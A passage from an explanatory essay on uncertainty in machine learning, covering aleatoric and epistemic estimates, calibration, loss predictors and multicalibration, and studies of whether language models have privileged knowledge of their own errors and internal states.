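To test this, Ahdritz and colleagues used 10,000 small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, each labelled by at least 50 people. They treated the tally of a picture's labels as its true distribution. They trained an ordinary classifier on one label per picture, then sorted the pictures into 100 groups by the classifier's most likely label and the probability it gave that label. They used half of the pictures to replace each group's forecast with a collection of label tallies, and tested the result on the other half.

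The average error in the aleatoric estimate was 0.501 with one label per picture, 0.307 with two, 0.158 with five, 0.088 with ten and 0.026 with 50. An ensemble of eight networks, which never saw more than one label per picture, had an error of 0.308, about the same as the two-label method. With 50 labels, the method has nearly the true label distribution for every picture in the first half, so its low error mainly shows that the two halves are alike.

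Tallies of only a few labels underestimate entropy because they often miss disagreement. If people are evenly split over a picture, two of them will still agree half the time, and a tally without disagreement has zero entropy. The average entropy of two-label tallies for such a picture is therefore 0.347 nats, while the true value is 0.693. With one label the estimate is always zero. On a separate set of about 36,000 photographs of faces, labelled by emotion, the one-label error was 0.615, about as large as the labels' average entropy of 0.6 nats. With four labels the error fell to 0.139.

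The pictures with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or closely cropped, and people identified them easily. Those with the highest aleatoric share were mostly of poor quality, and people disagreed about them. One exception was a picture of a cat in someone's arms, which looks clear enough, but the labellers still disagreed about it.

Johnson and colleagues used the same pictures to test the epistemic part, comparing each method's predicted variance with the squared gap between its forecasts and the tallies. They also made a harder version of the task by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each picture.

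| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

The ensemble's forecasts were as good as the pair model's on both tasks, but its disagreement stayed at 0.014 while its actual error nearly tripled. Anyone relying on that disagreement would have had no warning that the second task was harder.

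### Checking a program after training

The same standard applies to any program that reports a mean and a variance. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) stress that whether the variance represents epistemic uncertainty is a separate question from how the program produced it. An ensemble's disagreement might meet the standard even though it came from random starting weights, and a carefully derived Bayesian variance might fail to meet it.

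In practice, a program may give every picture a slightly different mean and variance, which leaves only one picture in each group. Ciosek and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to both numbers so that pictures with similar values can be analyzed together. They then fit smooth functions that estimate how often the first label is positive and how often both labels are. The measurement error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pictures, so using four times as many pictures about halves it. The researchers prove that no method can do much better. Engineers can use the same functions to correct the program's numbers. After this correction, an evidential network's variance would depend on how often people disagree instead of on the penalty λ.

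Hoarau's epistemic calibration, which needs only one label per input, is a much weaker test than its name suggests. It requires the reported variance to equal the average squared gap between the individual members' predictions and the observed frequency in the group. But for any set of predictions,

average squared gap = variance + (mean − frequency)²

so the requirement holds whenever the mean is right, whatever the variance. Suppose half of an ensemble's members give a fair coin a 90% chance of heads and half give it 10%. Every gap is 0.4, the average squared gap is 0.16, and the reported variance is also 0.16. The ensemble passes, though a fair coin leaves nothing to learn.

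The test would still catch an ensemble whose 50% forecasts came true 70% of the time when its members disagreed and 30% of the time when they agreed. In Hoarau's experiments on the original single-label version of the animal and vehicle pictures, random forests (ensembles of decision trees) did worst among the methods the test was designed for, while Monte Carlo dropout did well. That ranking reflects whether forecasts remained reliable at each level of disagreement, so it is not evidence that the amount of disagreement was right.

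### A fact about scans that a program has grouped

Under higher-order calibration, a correct epistemic estimate equals real variation in the world. The coin program's 0.368 nats is the average divergence from 50% of the true chances of heads among the coins in the box. It doesn't match any property of the single coin in the forecaster's hand. The figure falls as the program learns because the relevant group of coins changes. After one toss lands heads, that group is the coins from the box that land heads on their first toss. Nine in ten of these are heads-biased, so their chances vary less, and the correct figure is 0.146 nats.

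However, the predictor determines the groups, so whether the estimate is correct depends on the program as well as the scans. Foglia and colleagues write that epistemic uncertainty comes from "lumping together points that should have remained separated". If a better program distinguished the clear positives from the clear negatives, a variance of 0.25 would be wrong for its groups, even though the scans were the same. The estimate could also become wrong without any change in the program, if a hospital's new machine produced blurry scans that doctors disagreed about.

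A nonzero epistemic estimate means something close to "these scans differ in ways that the program is missing". This is true of the mixed pile and false of the ambiguous one, where the correct epistemic estimate is zero. "The program can't tell these scans apart" is a worse paraphrase because it is true of both piles, since the program gives every ambiguous scan the same forecast too. The better paraphrase still mentions the program, which gives some support to the view that the estimate is partly self-directed.

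But the program needs only the first half of that sentence, "These scans differ". The estimate always applies to scans that the program treats alike, so if they differ, the program must be missing the difference. John Perry, the shopper with the torn bag of sugar, made a similar point with an imaginary people, the Z-landers, who know of no place but their own. When a Z-lander says "It's raining", the remark is true only if it is raining in Z-land, but the speaker doesn't need to think of Z-land as the place in question. In the same way, the X-ray program's estimate can be relative to the program without representing the program.

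The method that Ahdritz and colleagues tested on pictures is a harder case because its last step is a separate table, which converts the classifier's forecast into a mixture. If an engineer installs a better classifier and keeps the old table, the table will be wrong about what a 50% forecast from the new classifier means, so the table comes closer to being about part of the system that uses it. A model trained on pairs goes straight from the picture to its estimate without such a table, yet the two systems could give identical estimates that are correct under the same conditions. The conditions that would make an estimate correct therefore rule out some answers about what the estimate is about, but how the system arrives at it still matters.

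### Outcomes that happen only once

In her blog post *Calibration "resolves" epistemic uncertainty* (December 31, 2024), Jessica Hullman objected that second-order predictions have no ground truth. She argued that we can't sample from the distribution over possible label distributions because it doesn't exist outside our conception of it. One of Ahdritz's coauthors replied in the comments that it can be estimated in some settings, for example when several people label each picture or when a small model learns from a large one that can answer repeatedly.

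They are largely talking about different claims. For a single clear scan, the true chance that a doctor says "cast" may be 100%, and an estimate that gives equal odds to 100% and 0% does not match it. As Hullman says, those odds express a state of knowledge about that scan, and no frequency can show that they are right. Across the pile of scans, however, the chance is 100% for some scans and 0% for an equal number of others, which can be confirmed by having each scan labeled repeatedly.

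So the guarantees apply to groups. Suppose a calibrated model trained on pairs gives many coins a 50% chance of heads with an epistemic variance of 0.0005. By the bound that Johnson and colleagues prove, at least 95% of those coins have a true chance between 40% and 60%. The bound doesn't identify which coins might be outside that range. An estimate can also be right on average for a group but badly wrong for a subgroup, such as children, so some researchers require calibration within many subgroups at once, which is called multicalibration.

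A model can report its uncertainty accurately within a group and still predict poorly. A program that ignored the X-ray and gave every patient the same mixture would be perfectly higher-order calibrated if that mixture matched the whole population of scans. It would correctly report high epistemic uncertainty, but it would be useless for deciding who needs a cast.

The labels also limit what the estimate can be about. In the X-ray example, the true distribution is the spread of doctors' opinions, so a scan that every doctor misreads in the same way counts as clear. If the question is instead whether a particular bone would heal without a cast, each patient provides at most one answer. Ahdritz and colleagues accept that their method can't be used for such outcomes. They argue that the obstacle is inherent, because one outcome per patient can't separate the two kinds of group, just as one opinion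 per scan couldn't.

Finally, the guarantee covers new inputs only if they come from the same source as the labelled ones. Ahdritz and colleagues leave unfamiliar inputs as an open question. If the post office had collected many labels for every digit except seven, its network could be perfectly calibrated on those digits and still give an arbitrary estimate for a seven.

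## Whether predicting one's own errors differs from predicting the world

Some networks have a component trained only to predict the network's own loss, the penalty that training gives each prediction. This should be the clearest case in machine learning of an estimate about the system that produces it, though a 2025 theorem makes the case less clear for probability forecasts. The component can predict the loss better than the forecast already implies only if the forecast itself could be better, and its output then shows where to correct the forecast.

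### Networks with a second output

Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, attached a small "loss prediction module" to an ordinary network. The module takes in the activity of several hidden layers and outputs one number, an estimate of the network's loss on the current image. Researchers call such networks two-headed because one output, or "head", makes the prediction and the other rates it.

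Yoo and Kweon first trained the module to match the loss. This failed because losses shrink as a network learns, and the module mostly adapted to the shrinkage. They got better results by training the module on pairs of pictures to predict which would have the larger loss. People then labelled the 1,000 pictures with the highest predicted loss, the network trained on them, and the cycle repeated.

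On the CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles, the final network classified 91.0% of new pictures correctly when the module chose the training pictures, compared with 90.6% when they were chosen by the entropy of the network's forecast and 87.6% when they were chosen at random. The module made more difference in locating people's joints in photographs, a task without probability forecasts. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with the actual loss, compared with 0.45 for an improvised entropy measure.

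Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP* (short for "direct epistemic uncertainty prediction"), used an error predictor to measure epistemic uncertainty. They define epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, which is a predictor's expected loss on an input minus that of the best possible predictor. To estimate it, they train a second model to predict the first model's errors on examples the first hasn't trained on, then subtract an estimate of the noise, for example from repeated measurements. Unlike disagreement within an ensemble, this measure includes errors that all the members share.

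The second model has to predict errors that change as the main model learns. Training on an example usually lowers the main model's error on it, though the example itself stays the same. Lahlou and colleagues therefore gave the second model additional inputs, such as the density of the current training data around the example, and found in their tests that the example alone was not enough.

"DEUP: Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction" also reports a test in which a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 was shown photographs of house numbers. The rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error was 0.43 for DEUP, 0.38 for an ensemble and 0.29 for Monte Carlo dropout. DEUP and the ensemble did equally well at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

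### The loss that a forecast already implies

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, start from the fact that a probability forecast comes with an estimate of its own loss. Suppose the loss is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a forecast of *p* is accurate, its average loss is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

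A 90% forecast therefore implies an expected loss of 0.09, and a 50% forecast implies 0.25. Both figures follow from the forecast alone, so adding a second head to predict loss is useful only if its predictions are more accurate than these.

Suppose a clinic's program predicts that every patient has a 70% chance of keeping an appointment. Half the patients are over 60, and they keep 90% of their appointments. The younger half keep 50%.

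| | Over 60 | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 90% | 50% |
| Forecast | 70% | 70% |
| Loss the forecast implies | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Actual average loss | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Corrected forecast | 90% | 50% |
| Loss the corrected forecast implies | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The program is calibrated, since patients keep 70% of appointments overall, and its average loss is 0.21, as the forecast implies. But a loss predictor that uses patients' ages can learn that the average loss is 0.13 in one group and 0.29 in the other, which is more accurate than the implied estimate of 0.21 for both groups.

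Anyone with those figures can also work out how often the patients turn up. If *q* is the true rate,

actual loss = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)

For the older patients, 0.13 = 0.21 − 0.4(*q* − 0.7), so *q* is 0.9, and the same calculation gives 0.5 for the younger ones. Knowledge of the program's errors has thus provided knowledge about the patients. After the correction, the losses implied by the forecasts are exactly right, and the loss predictor provides no further information.

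The calculation fails for a forecast of 50%, where 1 − 2*p* is zero. The squared loss is then 0.25 whether or not the patient turns up. A program that gives everyone a 50% chance can therefore estimate its own loss perfectly, even if every patient always comes. This shows that an accurate estimate of one's own error can require little information about the patients. Gollakota and colleagues call this a blind spot, and suggest using several loss functions whose blind spots lie at different forecasts.

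### Groups that an auditor can find

The clinic's program is calibrated overall but not within each age group. Out of concern for fairness, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced a stricter standard, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They imagined a lender whose algorithm gives everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. Even if that estimate is right on average, the lender could turn away people there who would repay.

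A multicalibrated predictor is calibrated within every group in a specified collection, including overlapping ones. The collection can't include every possible group, because one such group is the people who happened to repay their loans, and perhaps nobody could have identified them beforehand. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore restrict it to groups that a limited computation, such as a small decision tree, can identify from the available data. They also prove that one can make any predictor multicalibrated without reducing its accuracy.

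Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, use a general version of the definition. An auditor is a function *c* that gives each case a weight between −1 and 1, based on the input *x* and the forecast *p*(*x*). The predictor passes if, for every auditor in the collection,

|E[*c*(*x*, *p*(*x*)) × (*y* − *p*(*x*))]| ≤ γ

where *y* is the outcome and γ is a small tolerance. An auditor that gives patients over 60 a weight of 1 and everyone else 0 gets 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.1 for the clinic, so the program fails if the tolerance is any smaller than that.

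Gollakota and colleagues prove that finding a loss predictor that beats the implied estimate is equivalent to finding such an auditor, apart from the blind spots. For squared loss, the argument is short. Let *d* be the loss predictor's estimate minus the implied one. The loss predictor's advantage is how much it reduces the average squared error in estimating the loss, which works out as

2E[*d*(1 − 2*p*)(*y* − *p*)] − E[*d*²]

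If this is positive, the first term must be positive, and that term is twice the score of an auditor with weight *d*(1 − 2*p*). The gap between the two loss estimates therefore shows where the forecasts are wrong. For the clinic, *d* is −0.08 for the older patients and 0.08 for the younger ones, and the advantage is 0.0064. Conversely, someone who finds a miscalibrated group can build a better loss predictor by adjusting the implied estimate for that group.

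What the loss predictor can find depends on what it has access to.

| Information available | What an advantage over the implied estimate reveals |
|---|---|
| The forecast | Forecasts of some value, such as 70%, come true more or less often than they should |
| The forecast and the input | Forecasts are miscalibrated within a group defined by the input, such as patients over 60 |
| The forecast, the input and an internal representation | Forecasts are miscalibrated within a group defined partly by the network's own hidden activity |

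Two-headed networks have the access described in the last row, the case that matters most for self-assessment. A network's hidden activity could supply the kind of processing cue that Proust's account requires, such as how late the network settled on "cat" as the top label. If late settling signals errors that the forecast doesn't allow for, a loss predictor could use this cue to beat the implied estimate. But late settling is then also evidence about the animal, so the cue can also correct the forecast, by lowering the probability of "cat" for pictures on which the network settles late.

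*Legible Failures* (2026) applies this kind of correction to language models that mix up who has which obligation in a text. A small program called a probe is trained to decode an answer from the model's hidden activity. When that answer differs from the model's output, the method pushes the activity toward the decoded answer. This method raised accuracy in all eight models tested, without using the correct answers.

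Gollakota and colleagues trained loss predictors on the inputs and forecasts of several types of model. As one would expect from the theorem, the predictors beat the implied estimate by a wider margin when a model's multicalibration was worse, and for groups with worse calibration. The experiments also show that ordinary regression methods can find these faults in practice, and Gollakota and colleagues recommend loss prediction as a simple way to audit a model.

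### A program that nobody can correct

People who use a program often can't change it. The clinic may have bought its program from a company, or a regulator may have approved only the current version. An error estimate is then useful in itself.

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) study classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is too low. They compare each classifier with an ideal version that accepts all its right answers before any wrong ones. They then separate the shortfall due to poor ranking of the answers from the shortfall due to the classifier itself. Better ranking can reduce the ranking shortfall without improving the classifier.

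At the clinic, the best guess for every patient is "will come", which is right 70% of the time. Suppose the staff can telephone half the patients to check. If they choose at random, the guesses for the other half are still right 70% of the time. If they use the loss estimates, they telephone the younger patients, and the remaining guesses are right 90% of the time, even though the program's forecasts and guesses haven't changed. Rescaling the forecasts would not help the staff choose whom to telephone, because every patient would still have the same score. Rabanser and Papernot find more generally that rescaling rarely changes the ranking of scores.

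This shows that error estimates can be useful when nobody can apply the correction. It is weaker evidence about what the estimates describe, because the staff could follow the rule "telephone the younger patients, since only half of them come" and make the same calls. Carruthers and Williams make the same argument about monkeys that opt out of hard trials.

A related reply is that a system may be too limited to make the correction. Błasiok and colleagues note that in a small family of models, such as logistic regression, the model with the lowest loss may not even be calibrated. But if the loss predictor is part of the system, the system as a whole can make the correction, because it already has the forecast and the expected loss and can calculate the true rate from them. A module like Yoo and Kweon's is an exception because it outputs a ranking, and the calculation requires the size of the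 expected loss.

A separate error predictor has less to find when the network is large. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a network with nearly the lowest loss possible for its size is multicalibrated with respect to smaller networks, called auditors here, for all but a limited number of sizes. With auditors of 100 units and a tolerance of about 0.1, there are at most 10,200 exceptions, however many sizes one considers. This is because if an auditor could find a fault, a slightly larger network could include the auditor's correction and reduce the loss, and the loss can fall by a sizeable amount only a limited number of times.

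Gollakota and colleagues conclude that, in a two-headed network, the loss head should ideally be no better than the implied estimate by the end of training. They compare this to how some image generators are trained, where one network makes pictures and another is trained to detect the fakes. The detector helps during training, but if training succeeds, it can no longer distinguish the fakes from real pictures.

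Błasiok and colleagues' theorem concerns the best networks of a given size, which training may not find, so real networks often fall short of this ideal. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) tests language models that judge whether a program is correct. On familiar kinds of data, the models' hidden activity predicted whether a verdict was right far better than their confidence did. If the confidence is a probability, the theorem implies that someone could use the same activity to improve the confidence.

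### Unfamiliar inputs

The equivalence concerns averages over the data used in the test. A network could be multicalibrated on one hospital's patients but make large errors on another's, where a loss predictor might have a great advantage. Someone who favours the self-directed reading could say that self-knowledge becomes valuable in such cases. "I tend to go wrong on unfamiliar things" seems to be knowledge about a learner rather than about any particular subject.

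Evidence on whether error predictors work in new conditions is mixed. In the tests of code verdicts, when the language changed, the best method for one model beat the others only modestly, and for another model no method was significantly ahead. The probe in *Legible Failures* did better. In all six models tested, it beat the model's own confidence on average when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interference was new.

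*Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* (2025) reports a similar success with a program that writes text by filling in gaps. Its error predictor was trained on a single collection of text and lost only a little accuracy on others, including computer code. The paper concludes that the predictor had learned general patterns in the program's errors, which would be knowledge about the program. But a predictor would also do well if it had learned only about text, such as which words look out of place in almost any passage.

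A correct loss estimate is harder to obtain on unfamiliar inputs, but we can still infer the same things about the world from it. For example, if 90% forecasts on a new kind of scan have an average loss of 0.41, instead of the 0.09 they imply, then by the formula only 50% of them come true.

### When there is no forecast to correct

Some tasks provide no implied loss. A program that outlines tumours in scans may output only a shape, so the theorem's comparison between a loss predictor and the implied loss can't be made. Gollakota and colleagues accept that two-headed networks may be useful for such tasks. Yoo and Kweon's larger gain in locating joints, where the network gave no probabilities, is consistent with this.

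Knowing the error is also less informative here. If a loss predictor estimates that an outline covers 80% of the right area, that doesn't show which edge is wrong. A single number like a loss is enough to correct the chance of a yes-or-no event, but a shape depends on many numbers. Even when the prediction is a single number, such as the valley program's temperature, the size of the error doesn't give its direction.

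So in these tasks a system could estimate its error well and still be unable to use the estimate to correct its answer. The estimate can still be restated as a claim about the world alone, such as "the tumour has one of the shapes that this outline mostly covers". The system can restate it this way only while it still has the outline, as with the student's exam answer.

### The same information with different conditions for being right

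The theorem gives the world-directed view a good argument against treating loss prediction as a special source of self-knowledge. For yes-or-no forecasts away from the blind spots, whatever a loss predictor adds to the forecast is also information about the outcomes. It also doesn't matter whether the loss predictor belongs to the system it rates. Gollakota and colleagues point out that a hospital may predict the errors of a purchased X-ray program better than the program's own forecasts do, because the hospital also has access to the patients' histories.

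But the theorem doesn't show that a claim about losses has the same content as a claim about outcomes. Inferring a rate of 90% from a loss of 0.13 requires knowing that the forecast was 70%. If the forecast had been 20%, the same loss would have implied a rate of 15%. The forecast is an additional premise, much as a person's own answer is in Fleming and Daw's model.

One of the two claims can also become false while the other stays true. Suppose the clinic installs the corrected program and keeps the old loss predictor. "Patients over 60 keep 90% of their appointments" is still true, but the loss predictor's figure of 0.13 is now wrong, because the new program's loss is 0.09. The patients haven't changed, so the loss predictor is wrong about the program. By this test, when the predictor and the loss predictor form one system, a loss estimate is at least partly about the system that makes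 it, though the test doesn't require the system to represent the predictor as itself.

The same test counts against extending this conclusion to the loss that a forecast implies. If the clinic's program calculates an expected loss of 0.21 from its own 70% forecast, that figure changes automatically whenever the forecast does, so changing the program can't make it out of date. It is wrong about a group of patients only if the forecast is also wrong about them. DEUP's error predictor is at the other extreme, because it uses a separate estimate of how much relevant data the learner has. If that estimate is out of date, the predicted error can be wrong even when nobody has misjudged anything about the world.

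## Whether language models' confidence concerns themselves or the question

A chatbot asked for the capital of Australia may answer "Canberra, and I'm 90% sure." The 90% is worded as a statement about the chatbot, but it could come entirely from features of the question, such as how well known the answer is. In that case, another language model could have estimated it equally well. Researchers have tested this by having models predict one another's mistakes.

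### Reading uncertainty from a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can measure its uncertainty by the probability of the chosen token or by the entropy of the whole distribution. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* classes both measures as aleatoric because it calculates them with the network's weights held fixed. The label is misleading for questions of fact. If a model spreads its probability over forty possible birth years for a composer, the spread mostly reflects what the model hasn't learned, since the composer was born in only one of them. To measure epistemic uncertainty, the paper estimates how much a token's probability would change if the weights changed slightly.

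Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how much its answers disagree. This resembles an ensemble, but all the answers come from one network with one set of probabilities, so their disagreement reflects total uncertainty. For example, even a model that can correctly list every city in France will give varied answers when repeatedly asked to name one.

Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask it whether its answer is correct and record the probability it gives to "yes". Or they can train a probe to predict from the model's hidden activity whether an answer will be right. All three methods estimate the chance of a wrong answer, whether the cause is an ambiguous question or a gap in what the model has learned, so they too combine the two kinds of uncertainty.

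### Swapping the predictor

Suppose models A and B each learn to predict which questions A will get wrong, using the same record of A's past answers. If B predicts A's errors as well as A does, A's confidence may reflect only how hard the questions are. If each model predicts its own errors better than the other model does, and the two are equally good predictors overall, each has some information about itself that the other lacks. The invented figures below show this pattern.

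| Correct predictions (invented) | About model A | About model B |
|---|---|---|
| By model A | 80% | 74% |
| By model B | 72% | 78% |

The models average 79% when predicting themselves and 73% when predicting each other, a self-advantage of 6 points. Comparing these averages corrects for A being a slightly better predictor than B. The first column alone could be misleading, because A would also beat B at predicting A if it were better at predicting both models.

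A self-advantage might reveal what philosophers call "privileged access". *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains the term with the example of hunger. People can tell that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, but everyone else has to look for signs.

However, the test concerns where information comes from, which doesn't determine what it is about. A man may be the only person who remembers where he left his keys, but his memory is about the keys. Conversely, a student who learns from her exam results that she is bad at chemistry has a thought about herself, although anyone who saw the results could conclude the same about her. A self-advantage would therefore show that a model's confidence reflects more than difficulty that any reader could see, but it wouldn't show that the confidence is about the model itself.

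### Early results

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models' probabilities were fairly well calibrated when the answer options were in a suitable format, as Lindsey recounts in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). They also trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. But a model can be well calibrated without privileged access to its own internal states, just as an experienced examiner can often predict which questions a class will get wrong.

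In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same record of that behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did.

Siyuan Song and colleagues objected that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and each model is most similar to itself. They found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity would produce. In another of their tests, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

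### Predicting right and wrong answers

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) applied the cross-model test to confidence. They trained two large open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict from an exam question alone whether each model would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were 77.6% accurate, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were 78.2% accurate. But Llama answers about 78.3% of such questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done just as well.

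The AUROC is a more informative measure: the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Predicting Qwen | Predicting Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

The average is 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for predicting the other model. With about 3,500 test questions, chance could easily produce a difference this small.

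When the predictors could also see the answers, the order reversed, with averages of 0.813 for self-prediction and 0.830 for predicting the other model. Xiao and colleagues attribute this mainly to Qwen, which has learned more of the right answers and so is better at judging Llama's. A model may also be worse at judging its own answers, because a model that has learned something false will probably mark it as correct. In another test, without training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.819 to 0.844 when judging four other models but 0.794 when judging itself.

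Skill at predicting errors also transferred between models. A Qwen3-8B trained on the results of eight models predicted its own correctness better than a Qwen3-8B trained only on its own results, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. It also predicted the correctness of Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, better than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own results. Having eight sets of results probably helped. But if these predictions relied mainly on self-knowledge, other models' results should have been a poor substitute for a model's own.

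Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide private information. They trained probes on the activity of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B at the end of each question, before the model began to answer. On the full sets of questions, a probe that used a model's own activity usually predicted that model's success no better than one that used another model's activity.

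But the three models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. So a sign within Llama that it is about to fail will usually predict that Qwen will fail too, even if the sign is specific to Llama. To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't.

A self-advantage then appeared for all three models on factual questions, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. In a follow-up that added the larger Qwen-3-32B, the advantage on trivia questions ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. Mathematics showed no consistent advantage, and a problem that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others. On the factual tasks, the advantage was absent from the networks' early layers and grew from about a third of the way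 through. This would be expected if the probes were detecting whether the model had retrieved a fact, which depends on what that particular model has stored.

The choice of questions may exaggerate the effect. If a probe on Llama's activity treats a sign that Llama will fail as a sign that Qwen will too, it will be wrong on these questions whenever the sign is right about Llama. That probe could do worse than one on Qwen's own activity even if Qwen had no private information. But this could happen only if Llama had some private information, so the result is still evidence that at least one model in each pair has it.

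### What the probes may be detecting instead

A probe can predict a model's errors without detecting what the model knows. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that is weak on history but knows about Abraham Lincoln. A probe that has learned only to recognise history questions will predict that the model can't answer one about Lincoln. Because it will be right about most history questions, it will seem to detect what the model doesn't know, when it is only detecting the subject of the question. Ashuach and colleagues found that the names and nouns in factual questions were enough to reproduce much of their probes' success.

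A model usually endorses its right answers and rejects its wrong ones, so a probe trained to detect correctness might be detecting endorsement instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this using cases where a model confidently endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. In four models with up to 14 billion parameters, the usual probes often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones.

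Such a probe detects the model's own verdict, but this does not support the self-directed view, because a wrong verdict on a question about Australia is still about Australia. A probe that follows the wrong verdict shows only that the mistake can be detected in the model's activity.

### Predicting other things about oneself

Models have also predicted features of their behaviour other than correctness. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes an experiment by Song and colleagues in which a model reported its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens. When the prompt called for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the true setting was. Another model that saw the same prompt and sentence could judge the temperature just as well, so a correct report may not come from self-inspection.

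*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own past behaviour and had them predict what they would do in new tests. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with what they did, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records. Claude may be better at analysing the records, but the models also predicted their own behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's, and also found that neither had an advantage on claims about itself.

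*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong, along with the correct answer. One Llama model proposed "What is the capital of France?" and wrote that it might choose Berlin. When it was later given the question, it answered correctly. Larger models made similar proposals, and none pointed out that if they could supply the correct answer, they should be able to choose it.

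Other studies support privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their answers with those of other models that had given the same answers. A model's own explanations were more useful for predicting what it would do in other cases, even when the other explanations came from stronger models. Some models could have drawn on reasoning they had already written out, but the effect also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning beforehand. However, a model's explanation may contain clues to its habits without describing them accurately.

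In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel consider a study by Plunkett and colleagues the best-controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose flats, refrigerators and other things for 100 imaginary people. The researchers randomly set how much each person cared about five features, and showed the models only examples of the person's choices. In a separate conversation, the models then reported how much weight they gave each feature. Their reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights implied by their choices. Versions without this training produced correlations near zero, so common sense about the items was not enough to produce accurate reports.

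The models could not have inferred the weights from their answers either, because they gave those answers in other conversations. But an outsider could estimate the weights by watching enough of the choices, as the researchers did. Plunkett and colleagues also note that training may have stored facts about the models' preferences, which the models could later recall without monitoring any decision. A person can likewise know that they prefer tea to coffee without observing themselves choose it.

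Most of these studies used models much weaker than the strongest ones available in late 2026. Size alone may not improve results, since *The Self-Execution Benchmark* found that larger models did not consistently do better.

### Planting a concept in the model's activity

In most of these tests, the question or the model's own text may give away the answer. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, avoided this by changing the internal activity of the company's Claude models. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activity in response to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity in another conversation, which introduced the concept without any mention of dust in the text.

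The prompt told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. To succeed, a model had to name the concept correctly and report the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. Anthropic's released models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

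Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. But the prompt mattered a lot. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no mention of injections, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the planted concept.

Lindsey counts a model as introspectively aware only if its report is accurate, depends on the internal state, and draws on a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model registers a fact about its state before putting it into words. Without the last condition, a model could count as introspectively aware when a planted pattern for "love" simply pushed it to complete "I am thinking about" with "love". Lindsey says the experiments do not directly demonstrate such representations.

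Injection experiments offer indirect evidence. A pattern for "dust" makes a model more likely to say "dust", but it has no obvious connection with answering "yes" to a question about injected thoughts, so some further step must lead from the pattern to that answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a similar argument, that detecting an injection is the strongest existing test because the planted concept is unrelated to the idea of injection. Lindsey adds that the model may register only one property of the planted thought, such as that it is out of place.

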